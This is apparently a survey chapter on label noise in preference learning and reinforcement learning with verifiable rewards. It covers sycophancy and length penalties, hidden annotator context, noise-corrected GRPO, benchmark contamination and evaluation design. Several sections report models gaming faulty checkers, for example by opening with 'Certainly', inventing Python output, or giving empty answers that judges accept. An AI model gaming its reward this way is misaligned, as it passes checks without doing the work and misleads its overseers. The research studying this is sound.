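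Response length can grow in the same way when the reward comes from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), training against a fixed learned reward raised the mean length from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the reward was refitted throughout training, the mean rose only from 553 to 648.

The obvious repair is to penalize the policy for the feature in question. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from increasing during training. In the opening example, this penalty equals the fitted gap of 1.39 and returns the policy to agreeing with 20% of mistaken beliefs, its rate before training. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognizes both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

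Penalizing one feature of a model's responses can also make others worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy.

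Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. But confidence rose only slightly compared with the loss of accuracy, so the result is stronger evidence that the penalty reduced accuracy than that it did so by shifting that pressure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data instead. They added pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated amount of jargon, padding or another feature, and trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in the RewardBench score. It fell most for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points). For lists and sycophancy, where the reward models had been no more biased than people, disagreement rose by 4 to 5 points, which is a reason to measure a bias before training against it.

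### Why shifted grades did so little harm

One recent experiment seems to contradict all this. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on graded labels, which run from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (much better). Their model learns thresholds that divide the reward gap into these seven levels. They corrupted the labels either by moving them one level, which they call systematic shift noise, or by replacing them with random levels. These are the average RewardBench accuracies:

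| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Accuracy was as good with every label shifted as with none shifted. The shifts were not systematic in the sense used here, although the paper explains the result by saying that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. Each affected label moved up or down with equal probability, so a +1 became a 0 or a +2, which still averages +1. A shift could turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference for either response, but it could not reverse a preference. Replacing half the labels at random did lower accuracy. A random replacement reverses a preference in 3 cases out of 7, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences.

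Thresholds could account for some real biases. If an annotator calls every slight preference a clear one, the model can lower the threshold for "clear" without changing the rewards. Suppose instead that annotators shift every label one level toward the longer response. Ties become slight preferences for the longer response, and slight preferences for the shorter one become ties. The thresholds don't depend on length, so the model can only fit these labels by rewarding length. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test this kind of shift.

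### Hidden groups and the Borda count

When 80% of labels favour one response, the labels alone don't show whether the other 20% are right, as in the opening example, or whether nobody is wrong and a fifth of the annotators want something else.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by *Borda count*, a response's average probability of winning against each of the others, which is named after a voting rule. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited and that annotators compare every pair equally often.

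The reason is visible in the logistic loss. At its minimum, no change to a single reward can lower the loss further. Leaving aside a small regularization term, this requires for every response $a$ that

$$\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The right side is the same total as predicted by the model, and it rises with $r(a)$. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

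Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that helps American students apply to college. In their example, 80% of users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The other 20% may be unable to attend college without the grant. Response A leaves it out and response B mentions it briefly. If annotators compare only these two responses, they prefer A 80% of the time, so A gets the higher reward, however much is at stake for the minority.

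Now add four clumsier responses that also mention the grant. High-income students rank A first, B second and the clumsy four last. Low-income students rank B first, then the clumsy four, then A. Response A still wins 80% of its comparisons. B wins 20% against A and 100% against each of the others, for an average of

$$\frac{0.20 + 4\times 1}{5} = 84\%$$

so B now has the highest reward. No student has changed their mind about A and B, and a 20% minority has won because of which other responses happened to be in the data.

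The high-income students could prevent this by falsely claiming that B is worse than the clumsy four. B's average would then fall to 20%, and A would win again. Borda counts are known to reward such misreporting.

The minority won in this example because it ranked many responses between B and A, not because it cared a great deal. Comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context acts like ordinary noise of the same size on every response.

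### Learning a distribution of rewards

The paper's proposal is to learn a range of rewards for each response. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels. This spread describes disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty), so it doesn't vanish with more labels.

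The win rate for a single pair of responses can't determine the spread of their rewards. Means 1 apart with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% win rate, and so do means 2 apart with standard deviations of 2. The model has to infer the spread from a response's win rates against many others. The formula also treats the two rewards as independent, so it can't represent that the students who dislike A are the ones who like B.

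Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They hid which criterion each annotator used, then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) above a safe one.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
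|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the mean of its learned distribution did slightly worse than the ordinary model. The gain came from scoring by the 1st percentile instead, which penalizes an answer that one set of annotators would rate very badly. The distributions also revealed the hidden context, since the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. These experiments tested the reward models without training a policy on them.

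Later methods extend the idea. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, measure uncertainty by how much the reward distributions overlap, and report that policies trained with their method kept improving for more steps than those trained with existing methods. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that reward models in general should output distributions, and derives a single adjusted reward from these distributions for ordinary training.

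In the opening example, a distribution would show that people disagree about correcting mistaken beliefs. It could not show that the 20% are right.

### Whether to model disagreement or average it

The case for modelling disagreement is that an average can suit nobody, or can hide severe harm to a few people. Elhassan and colleagues note that when clinicians disagree, the question may be ambiguous or they may accept different risks, and that safety often matters most in such cases. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for simulated robots, tries to avoid averaging incompatible signals in one reward model by training several and blending them. But the blend depends on the robot's behaviour and not on who is judging, so it still produces one answer for any given pair of behaviours. It can learn that people judge walking and door-opening by different standards, but not that two people disagree about the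 same walk.

But much of the disagreement between annotators can be explained without assuming that they belong to groups with different preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same response only 68% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and ties played no role, the formula for agreement between annotators would imply that each answer differs from the person's own settled preference 20% of the time, and that two people with identical tastes would also agree on just 68% of pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators who are hurried, or who must choose when they are unsure, may not be expressing a preference at all. If they aren't, a model that treats their answers as the views of a minority is learning from noise.

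Modelling disagreement also doesn't settle how the reward should account for it. A reward based on the 1st percentile gives any group larger than 1% a veto, whatever it objects to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Showing annotators some comparisons twice can help reveal whether they really differ. If they agree with each other about as often as with themselves, there is little sign of real groups, and averaging is fine. If they agree with themselves much more often, the differences are real, and it is usually best to make the context explicit. A developer can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, or have the assistant ask whether the student needs financial aid. When the context can't be recorded, scoring responses by a low percentile makes sense for serious harms, where a false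 alarm does little damage. For differences of taste, the average is good enough, provided someone has checked which group's preferences it regularly overrides.

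## Correcting noisy rewards while the policy is trained

When a task has a definite answer, developers often train the policy without a reward model. A program checks the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem against a stored solution, or runs its code on a set of tests, and returns 1 for right or 0 for wrong. If no program can check the response, a language model judges it. Training on these verdicts is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

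The verdicts can be wrong in two ways. The *false positive rate* $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the *false negative rate* $\rho^-$ is the share of right responses that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives both rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a common set of test problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Most errors by rule-based programs come from differences in notation, such as "0.5" where the stored solution has "1/2". Unit tests tend instead to accept wrong code, because a handful of tests can't catch every bug.

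### An unbiased reward

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the verdict. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

A wrong response earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. Solving for $r^*$ gives a corrected reward whose average is the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

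Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones. An accepted response then earns $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$, and a rejected one earns $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$. A right response earns $0.8\times1.29 - 0.2\times0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.1\times1.29 - 0.9\times0.14 = 0$. (The corrected loss for preference pairs comes from the same algebra.)

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

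### GRPO cancels the correction

Most RLVR training uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the checker scores them, and each response gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

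Replacing every reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, changes the mean to $a\cdot\mathrm{mean}(r)+b$ and the standard deviation to $a\cdot\mathrm{std}(r)$, so the advantages stay the same. The unbiased correction is this kind of change. If the checker accepts 40 of 100 responses, the accepted ones have an advantage of 1.22 and the rejected ones −0.82, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14.

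El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore also change the divisor. They divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which they get by subtracting the variance that the errors add. In the example, the errors account for half of the corrected rewards' variance, so the divisor falls from 0.70 to 0.49 and every advantage grows by a factor of 1.41. In Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, here 1.43.

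Neither version of the correction changes which responses in a group become more likely. If the checker rejected a correct response, training still makes that response less likely. In Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient by $J$ and the learning rate by $1/J$. These experiments use AdamW, whose updates depend little on the overall scale of the gradient, so the correction mainly weakens the KL penalty. The GRPO version also shifts weight toward prompts that the policy gets right nearly always or almost never. In the example, the factor rises from 1.41 to 2.2 if 5% of the responses are truly correct, and to 2.8 if 95% are.

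With a correction this mild, misjudging an error rate changes only the scale, as long as the two estimated error rates add up to less than 1.

### How much the correction gained

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models, mostly on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In some runs they flipped correct verdicts at random. In others they used an existing reward model as the checker and estimated its error rates on 20% of the data, after altering numbers in half of the correct answers to obtain wrong ones. These are some of the accuracies with Dr. GRPO:

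| Policy and checker ($\rho^+$, $\rho^-$) | True rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, random flips (10%, 20%) | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, random flips (30%, 40%) | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random flips (10%, 20%) | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random flips (30%, 40%) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath reward model (2%, 39%) | – | 70.9% | 73.2% |
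| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath reward model (2%, 39%) | – | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in all of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons, although on code with a real reward model it added only 0.1 and 1.5 points. But it's not clear that it helped for the stated reason. With light noise, the corrected Llama run beat the run with true rewards by 5 points, and recovering the true gradient can't explain that. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. At those error rates, however, it is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.007, which seems too small a change to explain the 11-point gain over the uncorrected run.

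The main experiments also left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a shorter test with Llama at the (30%, 40%) error rates, accuracy was 41.8% with neither clipping nor correction, 47.4% with the correction alone, 48.5% with clipping alone and 56.2% with both. Much of the damage in the table may therefore come from leaving out clipping, though the correction still raised accuracy by 7.7 points when clipping was used.

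Each result comes from a single seed, and one comparison happens to indicate how much that matters. With ordinary GRPO, they also tried correcting the rewards without changing the divisor. By their own argument this correction cancels out, yet with one reward model accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Chance variation between runs is a more natural explanation than their conclusion that correcting only the mean is harmful. If chance is the cause, the variation is larger than the 2 to 3 points that the full correction gained with GRPO. Several seeds, and an uncorrected run with a lower KL coefficient, would settle most of this.

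### Random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how random errors in the verdicts affect GRPO over a whole training run. The average advantage of right responses minus that of wrong ones is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The share of wrong responses therefore shrinks toward zero if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero, and grows toward one if $J$ is negative. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with flipped verdicts, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

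In this model, errors change how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. The model leaves out the KL penalty, though. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, because they weaken the reward signal and the penalty outweighs it sooner. Real training runs also stop at some point, so slower learning means lower accuracy when they stop.

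False positives lower the score slightly more than false negatives, even when both are random. At $J = 0.3$, according to Gupta and Joshi, the Python policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that while most programs are still wrong, accepting wrong ones adds more variance to the verdicts than rejecting right ones. This makes $\sigma$ larger and the advantage of right programs smaller.

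### Repeatable false positives

The difference is much larger when errors depend on what the response contains. A policy that loses reward for a right answer in one format can switch to another, whereas gaining reward for a wrong answer teaches it to give more answers like that one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can give perfect verdicts. They then built particular errors into the program and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows how often one sampled answer was truly right:

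| Error in the verdicts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
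| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding "Certainly" taught the models to open with that word and then reason much as before. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every response was rewarded, so the responses in a group no longer differed in reward and learning stopped. Rewarding "python" taught the models to write code and then make up its output, which is worse than doing the calculation themselves.

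The effect of rewarding a habit therefore depends on whether the habit goes with right or wrong answers and how common it is at the start. Two phrases, "let me verify" and "reason step by", were about equally associated with wrong answers. The first appeared in 6% of initial responses, and rewarding it did little harm because the policy learned to do the sums and dropped the phrase. The second appeared in 13%, and when it was rewarded, the policy ended up repeating the prompt and got only 2% of its answers right.

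The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide. Accepting only overestimates, or only underestimates, produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting both, but worse results, since it pushed the policy's answers in one direction. At the other extreme, a checker that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate near 100% and still only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. (A false negative that the policy can't avoid is more costly. If the checker rejects everything on one topic, the policy learns nothing about it.)

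Language models used as judges have exploitable flaws of this kind without anyone building them in. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge also accepted.

### Why some studies find almost no harm

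Several experiments suggest that RLVR hardly needs correct verdicts. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, although they measured similar losses at similar noise rates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half of the questions had wrong stored solutions, so the dispute is partly about whether a loss of 3 or 4 points is small.

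Zhu and Kang dispute an earlier finding that training on data in which every stored solution is supposed to be wrong comes within 5 points of training on correct solutions. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong solutions by hand and found that 8 were right. These had usually been mislabeled because the problem had several valid answers or the comparison program had missed an equivalent form. After a fuller check removed 16.4% of the data, leaving only wrong solutions, the gap grew to 9 points, and the result was no better than rewarding the policy merely for putting its answer in a box.

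The kind of corruption matters too. The wrong solutions in these experiments were the model's own mistakes. On such a question, the checker rejects every right response and accepts an error that the policy already tends to make, so $J$ is negative for that question even if it is positive on average. A correction based on average rates can't fix this. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true rates, and it did no better than plain GRPO. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong solutions that the policy can produce from those it can't. In the second case, the checker rejects all the policy's responses, so the policy learns nothing from the question but isn't rewarded for a mistake.

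Human errors can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and trained several models on the original and corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version.

Tolerance of noise also depends on the base model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct solutions with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong solutions in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama fitted the wrong solutions almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests it was memorizing them.

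### Gains from random rewards

Surprisingly, some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi recount that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

The best-supported explanation is that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on LiveMathBench, a set without this contamination, accuracy rose only slightly, and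 the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Contamination may not be the full explanation. Gupta and Joshi list two rival explanations. One is that clipping strengthens Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. The other is that the gains come from the strength of the model, on the grounds that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards with training data that probably do not overlap with Qwen's, and finds that clipped updates then mainly change how varied the policy's responses are, without drawing useful information from the rewards. However, the model could still have memorized the test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were given the same responses with the same random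 rewards and still improved by different amounts, so the outcome can't depend only on which responses happened to get a reward. Random rewards probably bring out abilities that a model already has, and these differ between checkpoints.

### Repairing the verdicts

Correcting for average error rates leaves repeatable errors in place, so improving the checker is usually a better use of effort. False negatives can be reduced with little extra training time. In one method that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small language model rechecks only the responses that the rule-based program rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and training time by 6%, though the recheck can introduce false positives.

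False positives are harder to remove. Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one. Doing this every 10 steps was enough to overcome the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required doing it every second step. The models mostly kept the rewarded habit while also learning to answer correctly. Another team retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31% of the time.

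## Testing whether a robust method has helped

A robust method can beat plain DPO for reasons that have nothing to do with wrong labels. Its settings may have been better, it may have moved the policy further, or it may just have had a lucky run. A test that rules these out has six steps:

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Tune the plain baseline as carefully as the method | That the new loss helped, when only its settings were better |
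| 2. Run both on the unaltered data | That the method is worth using, when it helps only after someone adds noise |
| 3. Add several types of noise at several rates | That it handles label errors in general, when it handles only uniform flips |
| 4. Train a policy as well as a reward model | That users will get better answers, when the model only ranks fixed pairs better |
| 5. Compare policies at equal KL divergence | That the policy learned more from the labels, when it only moved further |
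| 6. Repeat with several seeds | That a lucky run was a real effect |

### The plain baseline

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with plain DPO, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. Among 16 settings for the 4-billion-parameter model, the best scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means it would win about 85% of comparisons between them. DPO's whole gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it started. The effect was milder in *TGDPO* (2025), where lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised plain DPO's score on one benchmark from 34.8 to 41.7, but this gain is still larger than most of the leads that robust losses have over DPO.

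Copying settings from an earlier paper doesn't solve this, because the best ones changed with the model and the dataset. Flipping labels also changes the dataset, so both methods probably need fresh tuning at each noise level. Validation loss is a poor guide for tuning. The setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 is the worst. Comparing the policies' answers on a separate set of prompts is better. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings is often informative 20 to 30% of the way through training, so a developer can stop bad runs early. Tuning on very small models is risky, though. Two judges ranked the settings in much the same order for models of 1.7 billion parameters and up, but not for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

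Both methods should also get the same number of tuning runs. Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 points. The best result from 4 runs then overstates the true win rate by about 2 points on average, and the best from 16 by about 3.5. A method with an extra hyperparameter to search can therefore win just because it gets more runs. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a fairer procedure that tries seven values of $\beta$ for plain DPO and then four learning rates for each of the two best values.

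Plain DPO is often hard to beat. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), many DPO variants did no better than plain DPO, and some did worse.

### Unaltered labels are not clean labels

A run without added noise shows how much performance a method loses when the data is undamaged, as with DPO-PRO's 20-point deficit on the public health task. It also shows how much of a method's lead under noise was already there without it. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 5.2 points, but only 2.2 of those points can count as protection against the added flips, because the rest of the lead was present without them.

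But the original labels already contain errors. If a share $\varepsilon_0$ of them is wrong and a researcher flips a random share $f$, the total is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 + f - 2\varepsilon_0 f$$

because some flips turn a wrong label into a right one. If 25% of the labels were wrong to begin with, adding 0, 20 and 40% gives 25, 35 and 45%. Such an experiment never shows how the method behaves when nearly all labels are right. It also misleads anyone who sets the corrected loss to the "true" rate of 40%, which is 5 points too low.

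Coste and colleagues relabelled every pair with a gold reward, which gives a baseline with no label errors. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that such experiments leave out the difference between what annotators choose and what they want. They can therefore measure how well a method recovers from added label flips, but not from annotators' own mistakes.

### Beyond uniform flips

The corrected loss and the method in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) both assume uniform flips. If such a method succeeds on uniform flips, its algebra and code are probably correct. But this is little evidence that it will help with real annotators, who mostly make mistakes on close pairs or in ways that depend on features such as length.

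*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two situations by training Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, first with random flips and then with flips chosen by length, so that the labels favoured shorter responses. With length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO predicted preferences less accurately than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives little weight to labels that contradict the model, and these include the correct labels once the model has learned to favour short responses. The paper's own method stayed ahead under both kinds of noise, but this experiment measured only reward accuracy.

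Uniform flips still seem to be the usual test in papers from 2025 and 2026. The researchers behind SymPO, CRM, PORT and SARA all used them. The alternatives are less common, and most designs appear in only one or two papers, which makes their results hard to compare:

- **Flips on close pairs.** The stochastic noise that Gao, Alon and Metzler used in 2024 falls mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards.
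- **Ambiguous pairs.** *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulation in which 10 to 80% of pairs get a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so that their labels are close to coin tosses.
- **A biased teacher.** In a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is $w^{*\top}x$ for 20 features $x$, and a teacher labels pairs using $(w^*+\mu v)^\top x$, where $v$ is a random direction of length 1.

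In the teacher simulation, $\mu$ controls the size of the bias. The weights $w^*$ have a typical length of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If $\mu$ is also 4.5 and $v$ is perpendicular to $w^*$, the teacher's reward points 45 degrees away from the true reward and ranks a quarter of all pairs differently from it. The design is a good test for systematic error because more labels from this teacher would only reproduce the error more precisely.

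The most realistic test keeps the original training labels and has experts relabel the test pairs. This is rare, presumably because expert labels are expensive. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) comes close by judging data-cleaning methods on the models trained afterwards. Removing suspect labels worked better than reversing them, but the ranking of methods varied with the dataset, the model and the training algorithm. The paper had no verified labels, so it couldn't measure how many real errors each method caught, and it recommends building a partly verified set to do so.

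### How wrong test labels shrink a difference

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong labels in the test set. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

If 25% of test labels are wrong, a model that is right 85% of the time scores $0.25 + 0.5\times0.85 = 67.5\%$, and a model that is right 81% of the time scores 65.5%. The wrong labels halve every difference between models, here from 4 points to 2, and a perfect model scores only 75%.

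Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. Suppose two reward models rank 10% of pairs differently and one is 2 percentage points more accurate. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 1,000 correctly labeled pairs. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the measured difference shrinks to 1 point, and separating the models takes about 4,000 pairs.

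The formula assumes that the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's mistakes. A model that shares the annotators' bias also matches many of the wrong labels, so it can score above the 75% limit. A score well above the limit means either that the test set has fewer errors than the developer thought or that the model has learned to predict those errors, so it isn't good evidence that the model has improved.

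### Why benchmark accuracy need not predict the policy

RewardBench avoids most of this problem by using comparisons with known answers. RM-Bench is similar but includes harder pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. A reward model that scores well on either benchmark can still produce a poor policy.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with each of 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example responses. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. The table gives reward models' scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench, followed by the average task scores each method produced. The two methods were evaluated on different sets of tasks, and the starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO set.

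| Reward models | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage | 76–86 | 66–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 22–68 | 33–56 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 89 | 70–71 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 87–88 | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmarks separate the broken reward models from the decent ones, but they don't predict which of the decent ones will work best for PPO. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest scores on both benchmarks, yet barely improved the policy when used for PPO. The same three were the best for best-of-16, and across 113 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. A benchmark that predicts how well a reward model chooses among finished responses can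 therefore be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one way this can happen. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient in reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that gives a policy's typical responses scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no signal. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses. Cutting $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large. Because $V$ depends on the policy, a reward model that suits one policy may be nearly useless for another, which may be part of the reason lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues'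 results.

To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed a gold reward so that it kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.11. Five learned reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Training on less accurate models raised the gold reward considerably faster than training on the compressed reward. Across these six rewards, the gain after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative largely because of the compressed reward, which they designed to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the gold reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall.

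This matters especially for robust losses, because two of them can produce the same ranking, and so the same accuracy, but very different training signals.

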